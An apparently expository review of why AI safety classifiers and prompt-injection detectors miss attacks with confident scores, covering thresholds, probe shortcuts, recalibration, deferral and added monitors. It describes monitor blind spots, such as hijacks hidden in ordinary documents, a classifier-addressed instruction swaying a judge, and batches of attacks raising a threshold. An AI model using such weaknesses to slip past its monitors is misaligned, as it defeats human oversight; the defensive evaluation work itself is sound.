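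The Ethics benchmark raises a similar problem for the general-purpose models. OLMo missed 79% of the immoral actions in it, but many platforms let people describe bad behaviour, so a moderator could reasonably allow such text. Excluding Ethics lowers OLMo's average miss rate only from 54% to 50%, so this benchmark doesn't explain OLMo's poor result.

Even with an agreed policy, someone has to choose the point at which a reply counts as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues used a five-level scale, from clear refusal at level 1 to full compliance at level 5, and counted replies at level 3 or above as harmful. Level 3 includes replies that give some relevant information but with large gaps or many caveats. If the threshold were level 4, a judge that labelled these replies safe would be right instead of wrong. They also counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply but gave instructions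 that would not work, which someone worried about real-world damage might not do.

Hu excluded ToxiGen statements that human raters had scored 3 on a five-point toxicity scale. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the results don't cover borderline statements. The Aegis dataset instead keeps uncertain cases in a "Needs Caution" category. If one evaluator counts that category as safe and another counts it as unsafe, they will report different miss rates from identical scores.

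Hu checked the labels by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. Both models agreed well with the original labels overall (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87). Their agreement with the Aegis labels was lower (0.68 and 0.61), although they agreed closely with each other on those items (0.91). Of the 25 Aegis items, each model disagreed with the dataset on about four or five, but with the other model on only about one. The disputed labels may be wrong, or the models may share a different idea of harm from the people who labeled the data. A classifier that agreed perfectly with either model would be scored as wrong on about a sixth to a fifth of the Aegis items.

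Label errors matter most for confident misses, because a classifier should give a near-zero score to a harmless item mislabelled as harmful, and the evaluator then counts that score as a confident miss. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 items labelled harmful in a test set are actually harmless. A good classifier gives all 30 a near-zero score and misses 2% of the other 970, which is about 19 items. The evaluator would count 49 misses, but the classifier would be right on about three fifths of them. This share grows as the classifier misses fewer harmful items.

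An evaluator should therefore have people relabel the misses under the operator's own policy before treating them as failures. Relabelling only the misses would bias the result, because it can only lower the error count. The sample should also include caught items and low-scoring items labelled benign, some of which may be harmful content that both the original labeller and the classifier missed. The relabellers should not see the original labels or the scores, since they might assume an item is safe if they saw a near-zero score.

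## Finding out why a detector misses with confidence

A missed attack with a near-zero score can have either of two causes. In a threshold failure, the detector ranks most attacks above benign inputs, but the threshold is too high to catch them. In a discrimination failure, attacks and benign inputs get similar scores, so moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms. The scores of the misses alone don't show which failure occurred.

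### Telling the two failures apart

The evaluator should first check that the attack was in the text the detector processed, since many classifiers cut off long texts. Biswas's documents all fit within the classifiers' length limit, so truncation caused none of the misses on them.

The evaluator next computes the AUROC on the failing slice, using benign inputs of the same kind, then resets the threshold on those benign inputs at the original false-alarm target, usually 1%, and counts the misses again. If most of them disappear, the threshold was misplaced. If they remain, the scores can't separate attacks from benign inputs at that false-alarm rate. The reset is only diagnostic, and the miss rate at the frozen threshold is still the better estimate of the miss rate in use.

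A low AUROC can settle the question without a reset. Suppose a threshold flags a share *f* of benign inputs and catches a share *r* of attacks. Every caught attack outscores every benign input that passes, so at least $r(1-f)$ of all attack–benign pairs are in the right order. AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, which gives

$$\text{miss rate}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\text{AUROC}}{1-f}$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.424 must miss at least 57% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. A high AUROC does not guarantee a low miss rate, because a detector with an AUROC as high as 0.99 can still miss every attack at that false-alarm rate. Meta reports that its first Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 on English jailbreaks but caught only 21% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

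The table shows the procedure applied to some of Biswas's results. "Frozen" is the threshold set on direct prompts, and "reset" is the threshold set on the slice's own benign inputs.

| Detector and slice | AUROC | False-alarm rate, frozen | Miss rate, frozen | Miss rate, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, jailbreaks | 0.99 | 1.3% | 14% | 14% |
| ProtectAI, hijacks | 0.42 | 39.7% | 69% | 99% |
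| Prompt Guard 2 86M, hijacks | 0.63 | 14.5% | 69% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, harmful instructions | 0.89 | 14.5% | 22% | 68% |
| Qwen judge, hijacks | 0.91 | 0.1% | 81% | not reported |

If the frozen threshold flags more than 1% of the slice's benign inputs, the reset raises the threshold, so the miss rate cannot fall. If it flags less than 1%, the reset lowers the threshold, so the miss rate cannot rise.

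ProtectAI's detector clearly fails to discriminate between hijacks and benign text. So many benign documents scored close to 1 that the reset threshold rounded to 1.000. Biswas also tried thresholds set on two other collections of benign prompts, and with these the detector missed 75% and 100% of the hijacks.

### When the threshold is at fault

The language-model judge looks like the opposite case. Biswas concludes that it ranked hijacks well and that only its threshold was wrong. Resetting the threshold could not have made the judge miss more, but Biswas does not report doing so. With an AUROC of 0.909, the judge could still miss anywhere from 8% to 100% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

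A rough estimate is possible if the scores of attacks and benign inputs, after some rescaling that preserves their order, follow bell curves of equal width. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\text{miss rate}\;\approx\;\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-f)-\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\bigr)$$

For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, this formula predicts reset miss rates of 71% on harmful instructions and 97% on hijacks, close to the measured 68% and 96%. It is less accurate for ProtectAI's detector on direct injections, where it predicts 74% but the measured rate was 55%. It predicts 67% for the judge on hijacks, so the judge's threshold was probably too high, but a better one might still miss half of the hijacks or more. The formula also implies that missing only 10% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of about 0.995.

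Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, give a cleaner example of a threshold failure. In their scenario, an operator sets a linear probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaces the language model it reads with a newer version without changing the probe. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in the nine cases where they report the outcome.

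Most of the damaged cases involved extra false alarms, but in one the false-alarm rate fell by at least half, which tends to add misses. AUROC would not have shown the operator either problem, because it does not depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim also describe an experiment by Varshney on constructed scores. A new threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy when all the scores shifted together, but less than half when the difference between the classes shrank.

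Both faults can occur together. In Luo and colleagues' test on WildJailbreak, a better threshold would have raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 3% to only 25%.

### Why Prompt Guard 2's miss rate triples

At its frozen threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed only 22% of harmful instructions in documents, but it also flagged 14.5% of benign documents. Documents tend to score higher than the direct prompts used to set the threshold, so limiting false alarms to 1% requires raising the threshold from 0.004 to 0.013.

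The gap between the two thresholds is small, but many documents scored within it. Of the 60 attacks, 13 scored below 0.004, 28 scored between the thresholds and 19 scored above both. About 105 of the 778 benign documents also scored between the thresholds. The higher threshold avoids those false alarms but misses the 28 attacks, which brings the total missed to 41 of 60, or 68%.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it averages over all benign documents. A typical attack outscored about 89% of them, but to be flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate it has to outscore 99%. Biswas groups this result with the other document slices, where no threshold works. That is too strong for an operator who can tolerate flagging 15% of documents, but fair for one who can't, especially when attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, lowering the threshold from 0.013 to 0.004 would add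 about 290 false alarms for each extra attack caught.

### Wording and surrounding text

A reset can show that a detector fails to separate attacks from benign inputs, but not why. To investigate the cause, an evaluator can change one property of the text at a time and check whether the score changes.

Biswas varied whether an injected instruction's wording was harmless, as in the hijacks, or openly harmful, and whether the instruction stood alone or inside a document. The table gives the average scores.

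| Detector | Wording | Alone | In a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Harmless | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| | Harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Harmless | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| | Harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | Harmless | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| | Harmful | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognised injections would score an instruction higher inside a document than on its own, because a harmless instruction typed by the user is usually just a request. Five of the six average scores fell when the instruction was inside a document, and the other rose only from 0.001 to 0.005. The average for ProtectAI's detector fell from 0.52 for harmless wording on its own to 0.07 for the same wording as an actual injection.

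Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of a planted instruction. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model fits this description well, since harmful wording raised its average score inside documents from 0.005 to 0.072. ProtectAI's detector doesn't fit, because it scored harmless wording higher when the instruction stood alone, and the wording made little difference inside documents. Its scores seem to depend more on the surrounding document.

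Documents are also longer than bare instructions, so length could have been the cause. To check, Biswas surrounded the harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI's detector gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding, a difference that length alone can't explain. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model's scores stayed near zero with both fillers, as they had without any.

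The padding result has two possible explanations. Coherent text may hide the instruction, as Biswas argues, or the padding may itself look suspicious. Scoring both fillers without an instruction would help distinguish between them. The detector also flagged 40% of benign documents, so ordinary text doesn't always lower its scores.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the classifiers respond to surface form. Biswas added a short instruction, addressed to the classifier itself, to about 210 malicious inputs. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model's average score rose from 0.03 to 0.35, and its miss rate fell from 56% to 4%. ProtectAI's miss rate fell from 68% to 19%. Both classifiers evidently reacted to the instruction's commanding language, which is of the kind found in known attacks. The language-model judge partly followed the instruction instead, and its miss rate rose from 71%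 to 81%.

Biswas planned these experiments after seeing the main results and describes them as exploratory. They also rely on a small set of instructions. The evidence that wording and context affect the scores is good, but the explanation for each detector is less certain.

### Shortcuts in probes

Classifiers that read a language model's internal activations might be expected to do better, since the activations should carry information about meaning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* with probes on seven language models. They trained each probe on one set of benign prompts and one set of harmful prompts, then tested it on other datasets.

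On held-out prompts from the training datasets, accuracy was always above 98%. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, the probes caught between 0% and 43%. The false-alarm rates show that some probes did worse at their thresholds than flagging prompts at random. After training on one of the harmful sets, six of the seven probes flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts in HarmBench than of an unfamiliar set of benign prompts. The probe for Llama-3.1-70B, for example, flagged 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts and 5.4% of the benign ones.

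Wang and colleagues then examined what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the familiar datasets, so scoring well on them doesn't require understanding what a prompt means. They also rewrote harmful prompts to ask for something innocent in the same grammatical form, and the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. When they rephrased the innocent requests, probes for three of the models classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Those three models were right at least 96% of the time when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. The models could evidently tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, but the probes had learned to rely on phrasing.

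Training on only two datasets makes shortcuts especially likely. Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on many more sources, caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench when the dataset being tested was left out of training. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model caught at most 29% and 42%. The methods also differ in other ways, but broader training data probably accounts for much of the improvement.

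What a probe learns about datasets seems to overlap with what it learns about attacks, so it is hard to remove the dataset information without also removing attack information. When Fomin deleted the 16 activation directions that best identified the source dataset, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of injections and fell by 34 on another.

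Comparing matched pairs is a more direct way to check whether a detector relies on a shortcut. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* compares each attacked conversation with a copy at the same point that lacks the injection. At a threshold of 0.5, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean copies. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the attack's formatting. These errors are false alarms, but the same reliance on formatting could cause misses when an attacker uses plain text.

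Other defences rely on similar shortcuts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) attributes the success of word-based detectors on one benchmark to telltale patterns in that benchmark's attacks, and reports that the advantage does not carry over to broader tests. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that after language models were fine-tuned to resist injections, their rejection rate for harmless tasks placed late in a prompt rose from below 10% to as much as 90%.

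### Why unfamiliar text can still get a near-zero score

Shortcuts explain why a detector fails to recognise an attack, but not why it scores the attack at 0.001 instead of something closer to 0.5. The extreme score is partly due to how the score depends on *m*, the attack logit minus the benign logit. The score lies between 0.2 and 0.8 only when *m* is between about −1.4 and 1.4. Well outside this band, even large changes in *m* barely move the score. If suspicious wording in an attack raises *m* from −7 to −5, the odds of an attack become more than seven times as high, but the score rises only from 0.0009 to 0.007, which is still a confident "safe".

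Training also pushes *m* out of the middle band. The usual training loss for a benign example is $\ln(1+e^{m})$, which keeps falling as *m* becomes more negative and never reaches zero. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its logits lowers the loss on each one. Extreme scores may be justified on text like the training data, where the examples are easy. But ordinary training labels are only "attack" and "benign", so nothing teaches the network to give intermediate scores to unfamiliar text.

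Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for one family of networks. A ReLU is a simple function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its logits are linear functions plus a constant within each region. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *α*. Beyond some point, *αx* stays in one region for good, and there

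$$m(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_a-v_b)\cdot x+(c_a-c_b)$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are that region's weights for the two labels and $c_a$ and $c_b$ are its constants. Unless the weights are identical, *m* grows without limit for almost every *x*, and the confidence approaches 100%. If *m* is −0.05*α*, the score is 0.27 at *α* = 20 and 0.00005 at *α* = 200. Dividing the logits by a constant only delays this. The favoured label depends on the direction of *x*, so the theorem predicts confident false alarms as well as confident misses.

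The theorem doesn't apply directly to text classifiers. Hein and colleagues point out that it requires unbounded inputs, which rules out ordinary images because their pixel values have a fixed range. A text classifier receives a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so its input can't be scaled up without limit either. The three classifiers that Biswas tested are also transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size and so undoes much of the growth that the proof depends on.

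Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation keeps a network's expected output bounded, however far an input lies from the training data. Their proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained to convergence on squared error, so it doesn't exactly cover real classifiers. A bounded output can also still be overconfident. If the detector's log-odds, *m*, could never go below −7, it could still give an attack a score of 0.0009.

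Experiments suggest that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text classifiers on data increasingly unlike their training sets. The outputs tended to move towards the mix of labels in the training data, which is the best guess a network can make if it ignores its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed constants determined more of the output.

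Even this drift might not help a safety classifier. If attacks made up half of its training data, very strange text would tend to score about 0.5. If they made up 1%, it would tend to score about 0.01, and this supposedly cautious answer would be a confident miss if the text was an attack. Only one of the datasets that Kang and colleagues used was text, and they found exceptions to the drift, including inputs designed to fool the network, which attackers have good reason to write.

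There is also direct evidence that a classifier can stay confident when it can no longer tell classes apart. Shire and Kim cite an experiment by Sahoo and colleagues on a toxicity classifier that reads embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. Simulated drift in the embeddings reduced the classifier's AUROC to chance, but its confidence stayed high.

A short email with one planted line is mostly ordinary email, so a detector that has learned to flag openly harmful language may detect nothing unusual in it. This probably explains many of the missed hijacks better than their distance from the training data does.

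### Why the size of the shift is a poor guide

If unfamiliarity caused the misses, the slices least like the data used to set the threshold should have had the highest miss rates. Biswas tested this by training a separate classifier to distinguish the attacks in each slice from the direct injections. The AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 for jailbreaks, harmful instructions and hijacks, so by this measure all three were about as different from the direct injections as they could be. But the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 1% of the jailbreaks and 69% of the hijacks.

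The measure had reached its maximum, so a finer one might still show that larger shifts cause more misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with some kinds of shift, such as long texts and multi-turn conversations. But an alarm based on Biswas's measure would have treated all three slices the same, so an evaluator would have needed labelled attacks from each slice to find out which ones the detector missed.

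## Recalibrating, deferring, adding detectors and retraining

Lowering the threshold recovers the misses in a threshold failure. In a discrimination failure, attacks and benign inputs get similar scores, so the operator needs new information from a second signal or a retrained detector. Recalibration adjusts the scores to better match observed frequencies, which helps anyone who reads them as probabilities. But the usual methods don't change how the inputs are ranked, so the detector separates attacks from benign inputs no better than before.

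### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant *T* before the softmax. For a classifier with two labels,

$$p_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_a-z_b)/T}}$$

A developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples. Values above 1 move every score towards 0.5. With *T* = 5, the score of a missed attack rises from 0.01 to 0.29, which lowers its contribution to *S* from 0.99 to 0.71.

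At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier still misses the attack. A score reaches 0.5 only if the attack logit is at least as large as the benign one, and dividing their difference by a positive number can't change its sign. Benign inputs that scored 0.01 also rise to 0.29, so the new score separates them from the attack no better than the old one did.

At other thresholds, decisions can change, but only as if the operator had moved the threshold. Keeping a threshold of *t* after scaling is equivalent to applying this threshold to the original scores:

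$$t'=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^{T}}$$

Anyone who recalibrates a detector also has to reset its threshold. With *T* = 5, keeping the threshold at 0.7 is equivalent to raising it to 0.986 on the original scores, which adds misses, and keeping it at 0.1 is equivalent to lowering it to 0.00002, which flags nearly everything.

Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the Safety-Flag items and measured ECE on the other half, averaging over 20 random splits.

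| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 8% |

Recalibration reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no labels. OLMo ended with an ECE below 0.05 and still missed more than half of the harmful items. The conditions were favourable to recalibration, because both halves of the data came from the same seven benchmarks.

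Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on the 450 prompts in XSTest and applied it to all their other datasets. Average ECE on replies fell for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for the ninth, MD-Judge. On prompts, the average changed by less than one point for five of the six guards. Fitting the temperature on examples from the dataset being tested helped more. On WildGuardMix prompts, the XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples lowered it to 19.9%.

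### Corrections that move the threshold

Liu and colleagues also tried two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, treats the resulting probabilities as the guard's built-in bias, and divides each label's probability by the corresponding bias. Batch calibration does the same with the average probabilities over a batch of real inputs.

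Unlike temperature scaling, both methods can change decisions at a threshold of 0.5. If the blank input scores *q*, a corrected score reaches 0.5 when

$$\frac{p}{q}\ge\frac{1-p}{1-q}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ge q$$

Contextual calibration therefore amounts to using the blank input's score as the threshold, and batch calibration amounts to using the batch's average score. The table gives the blank-prompt scores and the average ECE on the seven prompt sets.

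| Guard | Score of a blank prompt | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.245 | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.706 | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.469 | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
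| WildGuard | 0.005 | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

Contextual calibration had the lowest average ECE for four of the six guards, but its effect on misses depends on a score that has little to do with attacks. It lowers WildGuard's effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.005. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, which has only harmful prompts. On OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are safe, it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%, probably because WildGuard now flagged many safe prompts. For the defensive version of Aegis Guard, contextual calibration raises the effective threshold to 0.706, which can only add misses. Its ECE on jailbreak prompts rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

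A worse problem with batch calibration is that many attacks in a batch raise its average score, and therefore the threshold. This probably explains why WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench rose to 30.6%. An attacker could send many obvious attacks to raise the threshold for a subtle one.

An operator who wants a different threshold would do better to set it directly on benign inputs, with the false-alarm rate in view.

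### Correcting each slice with MCGrad

A single temperature can't correct scores that are too low for documents and too high for everything else. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring calibration within each of many groups. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta to correct an existing classifier's scores. The developer supplies features such as an input's source, language and length, but doesn't have to define the groups.

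The method works on the log-odds of the score, written *F*. In each round, it fits a set of decision trees that predict the remaining error from the features and the previous score. It then adds the correction and rescales the total:

$$F_t(x)=\theta_t\bigl[F_{t-1}(x)+h_t\bigl(x,\,p_{t-1}(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $h_t$ is the output of the trees, $p_{t-1}$ is the previous round's score and $\theta_t$ is a constant close to 1. Including the previous score as a feature lets the trees find faults such as low-scoring documents being attacks more often than their scores imply. Correcting one group can miscalibrate another, so the method repeats the correction until log loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't reduce that loss, the method keeps the original scores.

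In the running example, if the only feature is whether an input is a document, the trees can only raise all 500 documents' scores from 0.01 to 0.08. With a feature that differs between the attacks and the benign documents, they could score the attacks higher. Unlike temperature scaling, MCGrad can therefore improve discrimination.

Tax and colleagues report that on a Meta platform with more than 120 models, MCGrad improved ECE for 86.0% of them and the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, for 76.7%. In separate live tests, it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. These results don't show how many missed attacks MCGrad would recover in a safety classifier.

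The main obstacle is labels. If the labelled documents include no attacks, the trees learn that low-scoring documents are always benign and push their scores even lower. Tax and colleagues warn of a similar problem with small samples, where a group of low-scoring inputs may contain no positive labels by chance. The method can then reduce its training loss by moving their scores towards zero. To prevent this, they require the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is an input's score, to exceed a minimum in each group the trees form. By this measure, 500 inputs scored 0.01 count for about as much as 20 inputs scored 0.5.

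This safeguard won't help if a whole attack type is missing from the labelled data. The held-out data would lack it too, so the log loss wouldn't reveal the gap. Labelling randomly chosen documents fills such gaps slowly. If one low-scoring document in 1,000 is an attack, reviewers would have to label about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Whether deferral catches confident misses

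Biswas predicts that a rule that defers low-confidence inputs will let confident misses through, but did not test one. Hu tested deferral and found that it lowered every model's error rate. Hu ranked all items by the model's confidence in its verdict, assigned the less confident half to a hypothetical reviewer and measured errors in the other half.

| Model | Error rate, all items | Error rate, more confident half |
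|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% |

These error rates combine misses and false alarms, and Hu does not say which kind deferral removed. For some models, the published rates limit how many of the removed errors could have been misses. Llama's misses made up only about 4% of all items, while deferral removed errors amounting to 30% of all items, so at least 87% of the removed errors were false alarms.

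Deferral must have caught many of Qwen2.5-7B's misses, which originally made up about 13% of all items. The model was wrong on 8.4% of the half that was not deferred, or 4.2% of all items. Even if all of those errors were misses, about two thirds of the original misses had gone to the reviewer. OLMo gained the least from deferral. By the same arithmetic, between 54% and 73% of its misses were in the deferred half, and deferring items at random would be expected to catch 50%.

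Qwen2.5-7B gave most of its verdicts a confidence near 100%, so this result seems to contradict Biswas. But a deferral rule based on rank can distinguish 99.9% confidence from 99.99%, so a miss with near-100% confidence can still rank among a model's less confident verdicts.

Hu's result is weaker evidence for deferral than it appears, because half of the items are harmful. A reviewer could find every miss by reading everything the model passed, which for Qwen2.5-7B is only about 55% of the items. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, the reviewer would have to read almost all the traffic. The usefulness of deferral therefore depends largely on whether the missed attacks rank above the benign inputs that also pass, which Hu's figures don't show.

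Some of Biswas's results apply to deferral. Sending inputs with scores between *t′* and *t* to a reviewer finds exactly the attacks that lowering the threshold from *t* to *t′* would catch. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, a review band from 0.004 to 0.013 would therefore recover 28 of the 41 harmful instructions missed at the higher threshold. The same band contains only about 40 of the 144 missed hijacks, and the other 104 score lower.

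Deferring to human reviewers can catch some attacks that the detector scored near zero, if the review band extends close to zero and the detector ranks those attacks above most benign text. A rule that reviews only scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would miss all of them. When attacks are rare, the wider band would take a lot of work to review, because people would have to read the extra false alarms from the lower threshold.

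Temperature scaling can change which inputs fall within a fixed review band. With *T* = 5, inputs that originally scored between 0.001 and 0.999 would score between about 0.2 and 0.8, and a band with those limits would send them all to review, including any benign ones. A rule that defers a fixed share of inputs, starting with the least confident, would select the same ones as before.

Good calibration is also a poor reason to choose a confidence signal for deferral. Hu compared token probabilities with the confidence each model wrote in its answer. For all six models, written confidence had a lower ECE, but token probabilities ranked errors better. For OLMo, written confidence had an ECE of 0.040, compared with 0.127 for token probabilities. But the error rate on items not deferred, averaged over every possible deferral rate, was 30.5% with written confidence and 24.6% with token probabilities.

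### A separate model that checks the guard

A second model can supply information that the detector's own score lacks. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard's decision was right. These models received the text and the guard's verdict, but no score. They were trained on datasets of attacks, harmful requests and benign text, 13 in all, and always tested on a dataset left out of training.

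The most accurate version gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples of right and wrong decisions. The table shows its results, averaged over the 13 datasets.

| Guard | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Guard's accuracy | Correctness model's accuracy | Wrong decisions identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 10% | 58% | 84% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 7% | 68% | 79% | 61% |
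| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 49% | 6% | 69% | 83% | 62% |

The guards missed far more often than they raised false alarms, so many of the identified errors were probably misses, although Faulkner and colleagues don't report how many.

Predicting that a "safe" verdict is wrong is the same as calling the text an attack. If an operator reversed every decision the correctness model judged wrong, the combined system would have exactly the correctness model's accuracy. The method is therefore a second detector, and part of its success may come from GPT-5.4 being much larger than the guards it checked. Faulkner and colleagues compare the method with trusting every guard decision, not with using GPT-5.4 directly as the guard.

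GPT-5.4 gave only verdicts, so ranking and calibration were measured on smaller models that produce probabilities. The best of these, a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, ranked correct decisions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 on unfamiliar datasets, while others scored as low as 0.55. Calibration was worse than ranking. Even the best ECE was 0.206, which means that confidence differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

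These rankings could support deferral. Using the best ranking for each guard, an operator could keep 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10% among them, compared with 33% to 44% without deferral. But Faulkner and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the test labels. An operator with new traffic wouldn't know where to place the cut-off, and the poorly calibrated probabilities would be little help.

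Some privacy rules prevent even software from reading production inputs. A correctness model tested for that case receives only a noisy digital fingerprint of each text. At the same 10% error limit, it could keep 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two guards' decisions.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

Another kind of second signal measures how much an input differs from the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built the MOOD benchmark to test this approach. Existing guards may have seen almost any known failure in training, so the team trained its own guards on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven types of failure it had excluded.

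The simplest of its signals is perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the words of a new one hard to predict. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the guard's internal activations:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(h-\bar h)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\bar h)}$$

Here *h* is the activation vector for the new conversation, and $\bar h$ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for safe training conversations. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count more in directions where safe conversations vary little. Feng and colleagues added each signal to the guard's score, using the largest weight that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

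The table shows the share of each failure type caught at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure type | Guard alone | Guard with both signals |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% |
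| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% |

With the Mahalanobis distance alone, the average was 38.1%. Feng and colleagues' published averages are higher because they also count familiar unsafe conversations, at 38.8% for the guard alone, 44.8% with the distance and 45.7% with both signals. The gain was uneven, and the combined system still missed almost every example of three failure types. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity works poorly when only a few words are unusual, because averaging over the conversation dilutes their effect. A hijack instruction in an ordinary email would probably go undetected for the same reason.

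Adding the Mahalanobis distance can also cause false alarms on benign text that is unfamiliar. On safe conversations translated into Swahili, it raised the guard's false-alarm rate from 0% to 98.4%. If 5% of an application's benign traffic were this unfamiliar, its overall false-alarm rate would be about 6% instead of 1%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance measure cut the Swahili rate to 7.6% and left the published average at 44.8%. None of the unsafe test conversations were in Swahili, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding this data also makes Swahili attacks harder to detect.

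### Why shared errors limit the gain

A second detector helps only with attacks that the first one misses. If two detectors have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the application flags anything that either one flags, the share of attacks that both miss is

$$m_{12}=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Two detectors that each miss 40% of attacks would together miss 16% if their misses were independent, 28% if the correlation were 0.5, and 40% if they missed the same attacks. The second detector adds its own false alarms in every case. To keep the total at 1%, the operator has to raise the thresholds, so a redundant detector can leave the pair worse than either one alone.

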